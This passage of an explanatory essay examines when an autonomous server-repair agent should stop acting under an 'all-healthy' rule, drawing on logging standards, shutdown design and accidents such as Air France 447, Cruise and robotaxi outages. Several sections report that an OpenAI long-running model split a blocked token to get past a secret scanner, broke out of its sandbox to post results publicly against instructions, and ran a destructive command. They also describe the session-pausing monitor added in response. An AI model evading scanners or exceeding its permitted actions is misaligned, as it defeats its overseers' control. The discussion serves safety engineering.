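Official rules for failed logging range from stopping the system to only telling someone. The US standards agency NIST covers the problem in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The relevant entry, copied in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires an organization to alert people it has chosen within a time it has chosen, and to take any further actions it has decided on, which may be none.

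An optional addition, enhancement 4, requires the system to limit itself when logging fails, unless it has another way to log. The organization can choose among three responses, which might look like this for the repair agent:

| Response in enhancement 4 | Repair agent |
|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Stops diagnosing as well as repairing |
| Partial shutdown | Keeps diagnosing and paging but makes no repairs |
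| Degraded mode | Makes only restarts, which leave a trace on the server |

The all-healthy rule corresponds to the partial shutdown. NIST does not include enhancement 4 in any of its baselines, the sets of controls it recommends for systems of low, moderate and high sensitivity. The high baseline adds a warning when log storage is nearly full and real-time alerts for certain failures. So even for the most sensitive systems, NIST relies by default on alerts, which help only if the paging channel works.

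US defence rules are stricter. *The operating system must shut down by default upon audit failure* allows a system to stay up only if availability is "an overriding concern". Such a system should overwrite the oldest records if its log storage is full, and store records locally and synchronize them later if it has lost contact with a central log server. MongoDB's *shutdown on Audit failure*, a request to add such a shutdown to the database, quotes an earlier defence rule that allowed an exception only if another means of auditing existed. The reason given there is that investigators could not trace unaudited actions.

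Tenable's *DISA STIG Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 v1r3* gives the setting that halts the machine when the audit disk is full. Administrators may make an exception and choose a notification instead, but only if they have documented with a security officer that availability matters more. They therefore have to weigh availability against logging in advance rather than during an outage.

The defence rules also vary with what a product does. In a list from ATO Pathways, most operating systems and databases must shut down by default, while many firewalls and intrusion detectors must store records locally or overwrite old ones. The difference makes sense because shutting down a firewall either cuts off the network behind it or leaves that network unprotected.

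The repair agent falls somewhere between a database and a firewall. Shutting it down does less harm than halting a company's main database, because the servers it looks after keep running. But its purpose is to keep those servers available, so the harm grows quickly if one of them is already failing.

The EU's AI Act requires logging but is less specific about what to do when logging fails. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For certain biometric systems, they must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August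 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Article 12 has no rule for what a system should do when recording fails. It requires the ability to log but, unlike Vault and the lane-keeping regulation, does not make each action conditional on a saved record. A system could meet this requirement whether it stops or continues during a logging outage, though other articles of the Act may limit the provider's choice.

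A working log may also leave out what investigators need. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what. The repair agent's log should show whether an engineer approved a restart and what information the engineer had at the time.

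### Keeping the log locally

As a compromise between stopping and acting unrecorded, the agent can store records on its own disk until the central log store returns. It can still record each intended action before taking it, and the defence rules allow this method where availability comes first. The two main limits are that the disk can fill up and the records can be tampered with.

A buffer of size C that fills at rate r lasts for

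C / r

Suppose the agent records 200 kilobytes of readings a second and has 10 gigabytes of local space. That space lasts about 14 hours, enough for most nights. The same space would hold a million repair records at 10 kilobytes each, so the agent should discard routine readings first.

Busier systems run out of room much sooner. When Kubernetes sends audit records to an outside service in batch mode, its buffer holds 10,000 records by default. At 200 records a second, an example rate from its documentation, the buffer would fill in 50 seconds if the service accepted nothing. Kubernetes then drops records but still processes the requests.

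How the system handles a full log buffer matters most during an attack. If it overwrites the oldest records, an intruder can generate thousands of harmless events to erase the evidence of the break-in. If it drops new records, the intruder can fill the buffer first and act afterwards. The repair agent makes so few repairs that it can reasonably stop when its buffer is nearly full, while there is still room to record the result of the last repair.

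A local buffer is harder to protect from tampering than a central store. The agent can't alter records in the central store, but an attacker who takes over the agent's machine may be able to edit the buffer before it synchronizes. The same attacker could force the agent to use the buffer by cutting its connection to the central store. The buffer is also lost if the machine's disk fails.

One defence is to link the records with a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Each record rᵢ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before:

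hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Changing an old record then changes every later fingerprint. An attacker who controls the machine could recalculate them all, so the agent needs to regularly send the latest fingerprint somewhere else. It could include the fingerprint in the test page that it sends to a spare phone every five minutes. The attacker could then rewrite at most the last five minutes of records without leaving a mismatch.

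The fingerprints would not stop an attacker from deleting the whole buffer or writing false records from then on, although an engineer could tell from the phone that records were missing. A local log is therefore good enough for restarts during an ordinary network outage, but the system should wait until the central log store is back before deleting data.

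## Switching autonomy off and back on

The formula A = M ∧ P ∧ L determines whether the repair agent may act at a given moment, but not what should happen to a job that is half done when permission ends. Suppose the agent is replacing a web server whose memory is producing errors. The replacement has to take over the old server's network address, so the two can't run at the same time. At 3:00 a.m., the agent takes the old server out of service. Ten seconds later, before the agent has put the replacement into service, the log store stops accepting writes and the agent loses permission to act.

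To turn autonomy off, the system has to reject new actions, deal with those under way, reach a safe state, hand control to people, and stay in that state until a restart. Some of these steps are themselves autonomous actions and can do harm.

### Refusing new actions

The separate program that holds the agent's credentials should refuse the agent's commands, because a malfunctioning agent may ignore an instruction to stop. Commands already sent are harder to stop. If the agent sends a restart command just before it loses permission and the network delays the command for a minute, the server will restart after everyone believes the agent has stopped.

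One remedy is to number the periods in which the agent has permission. The credential program attaches the current number to every command and increases it each time permission returns. A server that has received a command from period 42 rejects anything from period 41. Each command also needs an expiry time, because a server can't tell that period 41 has ended until it receives a command from a later period.

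Refusing commands one at a time may not stop a persistent agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their isolated environment, but this one often kept trying. In one case, a scanner detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole string. The model openly stated that it did this to get around the scanner.

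An agent like that will try to work around each refusal, so the shutdown has to pause the whole session and give the model no further turns. OpenAI later added a monitor that reviews the full sequence of actions and can pause the session.

### Finishing, undoing or freezing

With the old server out and the replacement not yet in, the agent has three choices.

| Choice | What happens | Main risk |
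|---|---|---|
| Finish | The replacement goes into service | It has never carried real traffic and may not work |
| Undo | The old server goes back into service | Its memory errors continue |
| Freeze | Nothing changes | The remaining servers may become overloaded |

The all-healthy rule, applied strictly, forces the agent to freeze, because finishing and undoing both change a server without a person's approval. Whether freezing is safe depends on the time of day. Suppose the company normally runs four web servers, each able to handle 1,000 requests a second, and the freeze leaves three running. At 3:00 a.m., three servers can easily handle the 1,200 requests that arrive each second. If traffic passes their limit of 3,000 at about 7:30, an engineer has four and a half hours to act. At noon, with 3,500 requests a second, one request in seven would fail as soon as the agent froze.

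A sensible rule therefore needs an exception for work under way, because the agent had permission when it began and stopping midway can be more dangerous than finishing or undoing the work. The exception should cover only short steps that someone has written and tested in advance and that don't need the failed component. Putting the old server back meets these conditions when the log store is down. The agent recorded its intention before it started, so the log will lack only the result. If the server readings were in doubt, the agent would have no sound basis for finishing or undoing the work, and it should freeze.

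Undoing is usually the better default of the two. The old server was carrying traffic ten seconds ago, which is evidence that it works, and there is no such evidence for the replacement. But undoing is possible only while the old server is intact. If the agent had already wiped its disk, the only options left would be to finish or freeze. Jobs should therefore leave irreversible steps until last, for instance by deleting the old server only after its replacement has run for a day. An even better design would avoid the dangerous middle stage by giving the replacement its own address, so that it could start work before the old server was removed.

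Actions that reach other people are hard to undo, even when the system allows them to be reversed. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of a benchmark task only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The benchmark's instructions said to submit results publicly on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then submitted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

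### How long a safe state lasts

Let s be the time for which a system stays safe after it stops acting, and h the time until a person has effective control. Stopping and handing over is safe only if

h < s

For the frozen web servers, s is four and a half hours and h might be 20 minutes if paging works. For a car on a motorway, s is close to zero if the system stops steering, so the car has to keep driving itself until a person takes over or it comes to a stop.

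UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets timings for handing control back to the driver. The system first asks the driver to take over, and it must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing the car to a standstill with the hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request, but it may begin at once if the car or the system has a severe failure. It aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

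At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The system may therefore have to keep driving for 19 seconds and more than 500 metres after the request. Everything it needs during that time must keep working despite the fault that triggered the request.

Pulling over can take much longer than braking in the lane. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work which found that the time needed to find a safe stopping place is indeterminate and could be several minutes. A second component could fail in that time, so the paper's design can fall back further while already in a degraded mode. A safety channel with simpler algorithms and fewer sensors can still manoeuvre the car. If that channel also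 fails, the simplest emergency channel uses no sensors and can only stop the car.

Stopping without working sensors is safer than continuing to drive without them, but it is a last resort because a car standing in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Stopped cars can also be a hazard to others, as when robotaxis stop in large numbers and block streets.

Spacecraft usually have much more time. In safe mode, a probe typically switches off nonessential systems, points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for commands from Earth. NASA's New Horizons went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto, after its main computer became overloaded. Engineers lost contact with it for about 80 minutes, and it resumed its scientific work on 7 July. A signal took about four and a half hours to travel each way, so engineers couldn't respond quickly, but they didn't need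 to because a probe coasting through empty space stays safe for days.

Engineers may block safe mode for a few hours, or limit the faults that can trigger it, during a manoeuvre that can't be interrupted. For example, a probe that is firing its engine to enter orbit around a planet will fly past if it shuts the engine down halfway, and it can't wait for advice from Earth. Engineers did something similar for the Pluto flyby. They set New Horizons to try to clear a fault and rejoin its planned sequence without waiting for instructions, because safe mode would have protected the probe but lost most of the observations it had travelled nine years to make.

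### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet when its measured airspeeds stopped agreeing, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigator. The pilots were already in their seats, but they lost control within a minute. All 228 people on board died.

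| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | The co-pilot who is not flying announces that they have lost the speeds |
| About 31 seconds | The left speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| Under a minute | The aircraft leaves the range of conditions in which it can fly normally |
| About a minute and a half | The captain returns from his rest |
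| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift, and it stayed stalled until impact.

Disconnecting the autopilot was reasonable, since the flight computers had rejected all three sources of airspeed. But the pilots took over an aircraft that had become harder to fly. The computers had changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", a set of control rules without the protections that ordinarily keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. The change also made the aircraft harder to keep level in turbulence.

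Freezing the controls would not have been safe either, because the last command before a failure may suit only the moment when it was issued. A few seconds before the disconnection, the automatic thrust had reduced power to slow the aircraft slightly. The disconnection locked the engines at that setting, 84% on the scale the pilots use, when level flight needed 95%. A pilot restored the thrust 13 seconds later.

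The computers had handed over control because they detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but no message on the pilots' display stated this clearly. Neither co-pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which gives pitch and thrust values that keep the aircraft flying safely while the pilots work out what is wrong. The bars on the main display that show a recommended pitch angle disappeared and came back several times, and may have encouraged the flying pilot to hold the nose up.

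Even the stall warning became misleading. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever measured speed fell below 60 knots, and the warning in effect failed open, going silent when the angle was invalid. It therefore stopped as the stall deepened. When the pilot later did the right thing and lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again.

The BEA, whose investigations do not assign blame, attributes the accident to a succession of events. The airspeed readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected as a result. The crew made control inputs that destabilized the aircraft, did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, corrected the flight path too late and too little, and failed to recognize the stall and recover from it. Among the factors behind these events, the report lists the lack of training in flying by hand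 at high altitude, the lack of a display showing the airspeed fault, and the pilots' difficulty in managing their surprise.

The disconnection alone did not cause the crash of Flight 447. Investigators studied 17 similar events using the crews' accounts. Those crews rarely used the procedure either, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what was happening. Their accounts suggest that the confusion on Flight 447 wasn't unique to its pilots, and that the design relied on a quick diagnosis that crews often didn't manage to make.

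The handover did not satisfy the inequality because s was less than a minute and the pilots never gained effective control, although they had their hands on the controls within seconds. A program might have given them more time by holding the pitch and thrust specified in the procedure before handing over, much like the simple controller in the Simplex architecture. Engineers would have had to verify that the program was safe in turbulence and at the aircraft's actual weight.

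### The Cruise pull-over

In San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi's safety response added to a pedestrian's injuries. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

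The engineers did not fault the car much for the collision itself and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, which was the last moment at which braking could have avoided her. The car started braking about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, but for less than a tenth of a second. It then drove about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging the woman, before its final stop. The engineers wrote that an attentive human driver would have known the car had struck something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

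The car moved because its software selected the wrong response to the collision. The car was meant to make an emergency stop and stay where it was after a serious impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic, after a less severe one. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate the collision could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and selected the pull-over response.

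A second error removed the last chance of avoiding the manoeuvre. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.

The all-healthy rule would have made no difference, because the engineers found no hardware or software breakdown that could have contributed. The software worked as designed, but from a wrong estimate. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion, and one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The dragging ended when a health check classified the mismatch as a malfunction and the software ordered an immediate stop, 5.8 seconds after the impact.

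The car had information that could have prevented all this. One of its side cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never identified or tracked them.

Pulling over is a reasonable response to many faults, because a car at the edge of the road is less likely to be hit. Cruise used it for malfunctions that left the car able to steer safely, and had the car stop in its lane if the main driving system failed completely. After a collision, though, pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or in front of it. The designers let the car move unless it had evidence of a severe collision, when they could have required evidence that moving was safe. A rule to stay still would need exceptions, such as for a car stopped on a railway crossing, but they are rare enough to list.

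A shutdown procedure therefore needs its own checks, at least as strict as those for ordinary actions. The repair agent's undo step would be harmful if another program had started erasing the old server, because putting that server back into service would send customers to missing data. Before undoing anything, the agent should confirm that the old server is still as the agent left it ten seconds earlier.

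### Handing over and holding

When the repair agent stops, the engineer it wakes has to understand a situation they didn't create. A page that reads "log store unavailable, autonomy suspended" gives the cause but omits the half-finished job. A more useful page would say that the agent stopped because the log store is down, that the old server is out of service and its replacement hasn't started, and that three servers are carrying the traffic and can handle it until about 7:30. It would also include the command that puts the old server back in service.

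The deadline is the most important item in the message, because the engineer uses it to decide whether to get up. It is also the easiest to leave out, since the agent has to estimate it from past traffic. A rough estimate is better than none, as long as the message includes how sure the agent is.

The agent should keep taking readings while it waits, because a frozen system that nobody is watching is safe only until something else changes. If a second server fails at 4:00, for example, two remain, and the deadline becomes earlier: the time when traffic passes 2,000 requests a second. The engineer then needs a new page, even if the first one has gone unanswered.

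People who take over later also need an honest account of what happened. By the morning after the San Francisco crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. According to the investigation, Cruise staff did not mention this in their first meetings with state and federal regulators. They tried to let a full video "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably kept officials from watching it properly. California suspended the company's permit for driverless cars on 24 October.

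### When to switch back on

A failed component often recovers briefly and then fails again. Suppose the log store works for two minutes, fails for one, and repeats this all night. An agent that resumes as soon as the store recovers will stop and start 20 times an hour. If replacing a server takes four minutes, the agent will never complete the job, but it may repeatedly take the old server out of service.

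A waiting period prevents this. If every component has to stay healthy for ten minutes before autonomy returns, the agent stays off until the store is stable. But a single one-minute failure then keeps the agent off for eleven minutes. The waiting period should be longer than the longest job, so that there is some evidence the components will stay healthy until the job finishes.

Separate thresholds for stopping and restarting also keep the agent from repeatedly switching off and on. If the agent stops when the log store's disk is 95% full and restarts at 94%, deleting a few files will restart it and the next few records will stop it again. Restarting only below 80% leaves enough disk space for the agent to work for a while before it has to stop again.

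Designers also have to decide whether autonomy returns by itself or a person has to restore it. On a machine with a safety guard, the operator usually has to close the guard and then press a separate button to start the blade, because the guard can be shut while someone's hand is still inside. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, UN Regulation 157 requires input from a person before the car moves off, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the car has been switched off and started again. A car that followed this rule after the San Francisco collision would have stayed where it first stopped.

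Requiring a person to approve every restart would be excessive for the repair agent. Someone who has to approve one after each brief network failure will soon approve them all without looking. Whether a restart needs approval should depend on why the agent stopped and its situation at the time.

| Situation | How autonomy returns |
|---|---|
| The network failed for two minutes and no job was under way | By itself, after the waiting period |
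| The agent stopped in the middle of a job | An engineer inspects the servers and restores it |
| The agent has stopped three times in one night | An engineer finds the cause first |
| The log store recovered but nobody knows why it failed | An engineer decides, with security staff if records are missing |

Before switching autonomy back on, a system should check both that its components are healthy and that it is in a condition it was designed to handle, because its situation may have changed while a component was broken. On Air France 447, all three speed displays were correct again within about a minute of failing. By then the aircraft was climbing out of the range in which it could fly normally, and the sensors' recovery did not bring it back.

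A common problem is that the agent carries out old instructions when autonomy returns. Suppose the agent stops at 3:00 a.m. with four repairs queued, including a restart of web server 3. An engineer restarts the server by hand at 6:00. If autonomy returns at 9:00 and the agent works through its queue, it will restart a healthy server during the busiest part of the day. Numbering the permission periods also prevents this, because a command from the earlier period is no longer valid.

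The agent should discard the queue and diagnose each server from scratch. But it should keep the log, which still shows an unfinished replacement of the old server. The agent has to find out whether the engineer finished the replacement, reversed it or left it alone.

### How OpenAI restored a paused model

If a system was stopped because it behaved badly, healthy components do not show that it will behave better after a restart. Someone has to change the system and show that the change worked. OpenAI faced this problem with the long-running model that had evaded its scanner. The company paused internal use of the model after these incidents and restored limited access some weeks before publishing its account on 20 July 2026.

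During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had observed. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and it trained this model to remember them better. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing and added the monitor that can pause a session. The user then reviews the paused session and may let it continue if the alarm was false.

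To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It reports no serious circumvention since access was restored.

This is better evidence than a demonstration on invented cases, because the failures were real. But OpenAI acknowledges that the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, so a rerun without a serious action could mean that there was nothing to catch. A small set of cases also can't rule out uncommon failures of the safeguards. If they caught every serious action in 20 independent cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or the share the safeguards caught.

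The label "low severity" also deserves some scepticism. In one of the missed cases, the model ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using, but the command timed out and did nothing. If the label reflects that outcome, the rating was partly due to luck, because a similar command might succeed next time.

Critics said OpenAI had switched the model back on using a standard nobody had formalized. OpenAI didn't specify in its account what result would have kept the model off. A company that chooses its standard after seeing the results can settle on whatever the system achieved, and it has commercial reasons to do so. These failures were new, so nobody could have written a detailed test for them before they occurred, but OpenAI could have set the pass mark during the pause, after it knew what had gone wrong and before it ran the test.

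The operator of the repair agent could do this with little effort. Suppose the agent had restarted the wrong server and the operator had switched it off. Before testing a fix, the operator might write down these conditions:

1. An engineer has identified why the agent chose the wrong server.
2. The fixed agent chooses correctly when the engineer recreates the original incident 20 times.
3. It makes no harmful choice in 150 other past incidents.
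4. Someone who did not build the fix approves the restart.
5. For the first two weeks, the agent may restart servers but not replace them.

The numbers are open to argument, but the operator would have to argue about them before knowing whether the agent had passed.

Conditions like these also have to cover later changes. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often, which it says has not weakened them. But each adjustment makes the monitor slightly different from the one that passed the test, so OpenAI would need to repeat the replay after every significant change to know whether the original result still holds.

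## What the rule costs

Even with a good restart procedure, every failure leaves the repair agent idle for a while, and servers it could have fixed stay broken until an engineer gets to them. The extra server downtime caused by the all-healthy rule therefore depends on how often the agent stops, how many servers break while it is off, and how quickly people can take over.

### Hours lost in a year

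A component's availability is the share of time in which it works. If the model, the paging channel and the log store fail independently of each other, the share of time in which all three work is the product of their availabilities. Suppose the model and the log store each work 99.9% of the time and the paging channel works 99.5% of the time. The agent's own availability is then

0.999 × 0.995 × 0.999 = 0.9930

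A year has 8,760 hours, so autonomy is off for about 61 of them.

For components this reliable, adding the separate downtimes gives almost the same answer. The model and the log store are each down for about 9 hours a year, and the paging channel for 44. An engineer who wants less downtime should therefore start with paging. Raising its availability to 99.9% would save about 35 hours a year, bringing the total down to 26, while a model that never failed would save only 9.

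Time spent switched off grows with the number of components. An agent with twenty components, each available 99.9% of the time, is off for about 174 hours a year, or just over a week. Having twenty is not unusual, because the count includes the network, the password store, the address system and everything else the agent relies on.

The literal and functional readings of the rule give very different totals once the company adds a second paging service that also works 99.5% of the time.

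| Arrangement | Share of time autonomy is on | Hours off per year |
|---|---|---|
| One paging service | 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.999 | 61 |
| Two services, literal reading | 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.999 | 105 |
| Two services, functional reading | 0.999 × (1 − 0.005 × 0.005) × 0.999 | 18 |

The same purchase adds more than 43 hours of downtime under the literal reading and removes more than 43 under the functional one.

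Real components often fail together, which makes spares less useful. If a fifth of each paging service's downtime comes from a shared network connection, the 18 hours in the last row become 26. But when components aren't spares for each other, overlapping failures reduce the total time the agent is off. If the model and the log store failed only during paging outages, the original agent would be off for 44 hours a year instead of 61.

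These totals also leave out the waiting period after each recovery. If all 61 hours came from five-minute failures, there would be about 730 failures a year, and waiting ten minutes after each would bring the total to about 183 hours. If each failure lasted an hour, the waiting would add only about ten hours.

False alarms can cause more downtime than real failures. The heartbeat monitor described earlier gave about eleven false alarms a day when it allowed three missed signals on a network that lost signals in bursts. With a ten-minute wait after each alarm, the monitor would keep the agent off for more than 600 hours a year. Many operators would gain more from better health checks than from better components, although checks also use computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring needs roughly 20% more computing.

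### Stops that coincide with incidents

An agent that is off for 2% of the time misses 2% of incidents only if incidents are equally common whether it is on or off. They usually aren't, because a single power cut or network fault can break the web servers and the log store at once. If the system is unhealthy for a fraction u of the time, and incidents are r times as frequent then, the share of incidents that occur while autonomy is off is

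ru / (ru + 1 − u)

With u at 2%, roughly the figure for the agent with twenty components, the share rises quickly with r:

| How much more frequent incidents are while the system is unhealthy | Share of incidents while autonomy is off |
|---|---|
| Equally frequent | 2% |
| 5 times | 9% |
| 10 times | 17% |
| 50 times | 51% |

If incidents begin ten times as often when a component is down as when all components are healthy, an agent that is available 98% of the time can respond to only 83% of incidents. An operator can estimate this ratio from old incident records by counting how many incidents began while some component was down.

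Each of these incidents also tends to take longer to resolve, because the engineer has several to handle. If six servers fail together and each takes 20 minutes to fix, the last one comes back after two hours.

### The break-even condition

Switching autonomy off is right when the expected extra harm of acting while degraded exceeds the expected harm of not acting. This is the earlier test for a fallback model, applied to any failed component. With q as the chance of a harmful repair, H as its cost and W as the cost of waiting, the agent should stop if

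qH > W

The values must come from the degraded state because a failure can change all three. For example, losing the paging channel overnight raised the average cost of a repair from $67 to $1,000 and the cost of waiting from $333 to $5,000, so acting once was still the better choice.

The condition doesn't depend on how often incidents happen. If they become ten times as frequent, the harm from acting and from waiting both grow tenfold, so the better choice stays the same but matters more. Clustering can still change which choice is better, because q rises if the fault that broke the paging channel also corrupted the server readings.

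The risk of a rare disaster could also make acting more expensive than waiting, even overnight. If one repair in 10,000 destroyed data worth $50 million, that would be enough, because it would add $5,000 to the average cost of a repair. In practice, nobody could measure a chance that small. To be 95% confident that disasters were rarer than one in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 repairs without a disaster, which would take 27 years at three repairs a night. A cautious operator might therefore conclude that the agent should always stop when something is wrong.

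When paging fails, stopping is the better choice only if the risk of the agent causing a disaster exceeds one in 12,500. An agent with that risk shouldn't act when paging works either, because a repair then saves the company only about $267 compared with waiting, which justifies a disaster risk of at most about one in 190,000. So if an agent should act when paging works, it should stop when paging fails only if the failure makes a disaster at least 15 times as likely.

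How much an unhealthy component raises the risk of disaster depends on the component and the action. A dead paging channel hardly changes the chance that restarting a web server destroys data. Losing the reviewing model could easily make disasters 15 times as likely if the agent can delete databases. The operator could also take away the agent's permission to delete data, which would reduce the risk whether or not the components were healthy.

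### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where every driver stops and takes turns. A car can usually do this without help, but sometimes it requests confirmation from a remote worker that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent a spike of confirmation requests, which created a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

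City documents show that the delays held up emergency services. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by *Fast Company*, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day, and that people had to remove about 60 cars by hand. One car blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters on their way to the burning substation by several minutes. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line.

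At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to *San Francisco Chronicle* reporting carried in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in groups.

A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. If remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour it holds 300 requests, and a new one waits 15 minutes. If arrivals then fall to 15 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another hour. Waymo hasn't published the actual rates, but any system that sends its difficult decisions to people is limited by how fast they can answer.

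The San Francisco stoppage was only partly a case of the all-healthy rule. Waymo blamed the spike in requests and didn't mention broken components in the cars, which generally kept their autonomy, crossing some junctions on their own and requesting approval at others. But the all-healthy rule also relies on people being available when a machine stops, and a failure across a whole fleet can occupy all of them within minutes. A company with 200 repair agents and one engineer on call would have the same problem if many agents stopped at once.

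Larger emergencies would strain the arrangement further. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants operators to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. More staff would help with a backlog, but they could not help a car that had lost its connection.

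Stopping in advance is much less disruptive. On 18 November 2026, Waymo suspended its service across San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay as a storm flooded streets, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Passengers lost their taxis in bad weather, but a parked car doesn't block an ambulance. The expected harm of not acting is therefore much lower for a car in a depot than for one stopped in a junction, even if the same fault or storm has made driving unsafe for both.

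### Wuhan, March 2026

More than 100 driverless taxis operated by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. The police cited a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

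Help was slow to arrive. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes a passenger stuck on an elevated road between fast-moving lorries. He said the emergency button was useless and the phone line on the car's screen kept disconnecting. After nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the side of the road, but he still had to call the police to get away.

Reports conflict on why the cars stopped. An industry insider in HK01's article suggested that an automatic safety self-check had stopped them. A commentary in 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which made the cars carry out a "minimum risk strategy" and stop where they were. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. Carscoops (2026), which puts the number of cars at about 200, cites an unnamed source who said that Baidu's engineers had commanded them to stop and collect data. NOWnews'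 *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！* presents the engineers' command as the investigation's preliminary conclusion, with a final report due by the end of May.

Neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of what caused the Wuhan failure by 24 July, although regulators had finished an industry-wide safety review in late June and begun issuing robotaxi permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Wuhan's transport authority had promised in April to publish its findings. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the cars were back in some outlying districts and that Baidu still hadn't explained what went wrong.

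The Wuhan stoppage can't count as a demonstrated case of the all-healthy rule until someone publishes evidence of what caused it. It would come close if the cars stopped because they had lost their cloud connection, which would then be the failed component, but not if engineers ordered the stop, because no health check would have been involved. Whatever the cause, the incident shows how much harm a mass stop can do, because a car standing in the middle lane of a fast road is not in a safe state.

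A component shared by many cars can stop them all at once, even if it rarely fails. Suppose each of 100 cars is stopped 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the cars stop independently, ten will practically never be stopped at once, and ten people could easily handle the stops. If every stop instead comes from losing a shared cloud connection, the average downtime is the same, but all 100 cars stop together. GSMinfo cites an estimate by Cummings that a stopped Waymo takes about 20 minutes to deal with on average, so ten people would need more than three hours to free all 100.

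Chinese regulators have since drafted a mandatory standard that would address part of this. According to 凤凰网科技, a draft completed in June requires a car to control itself sensibly using its onboard systems if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A car that lost its connection could still end its trip, but it would have to be able to reach a suitable stopping place on its own.

### Google makes a check fail open

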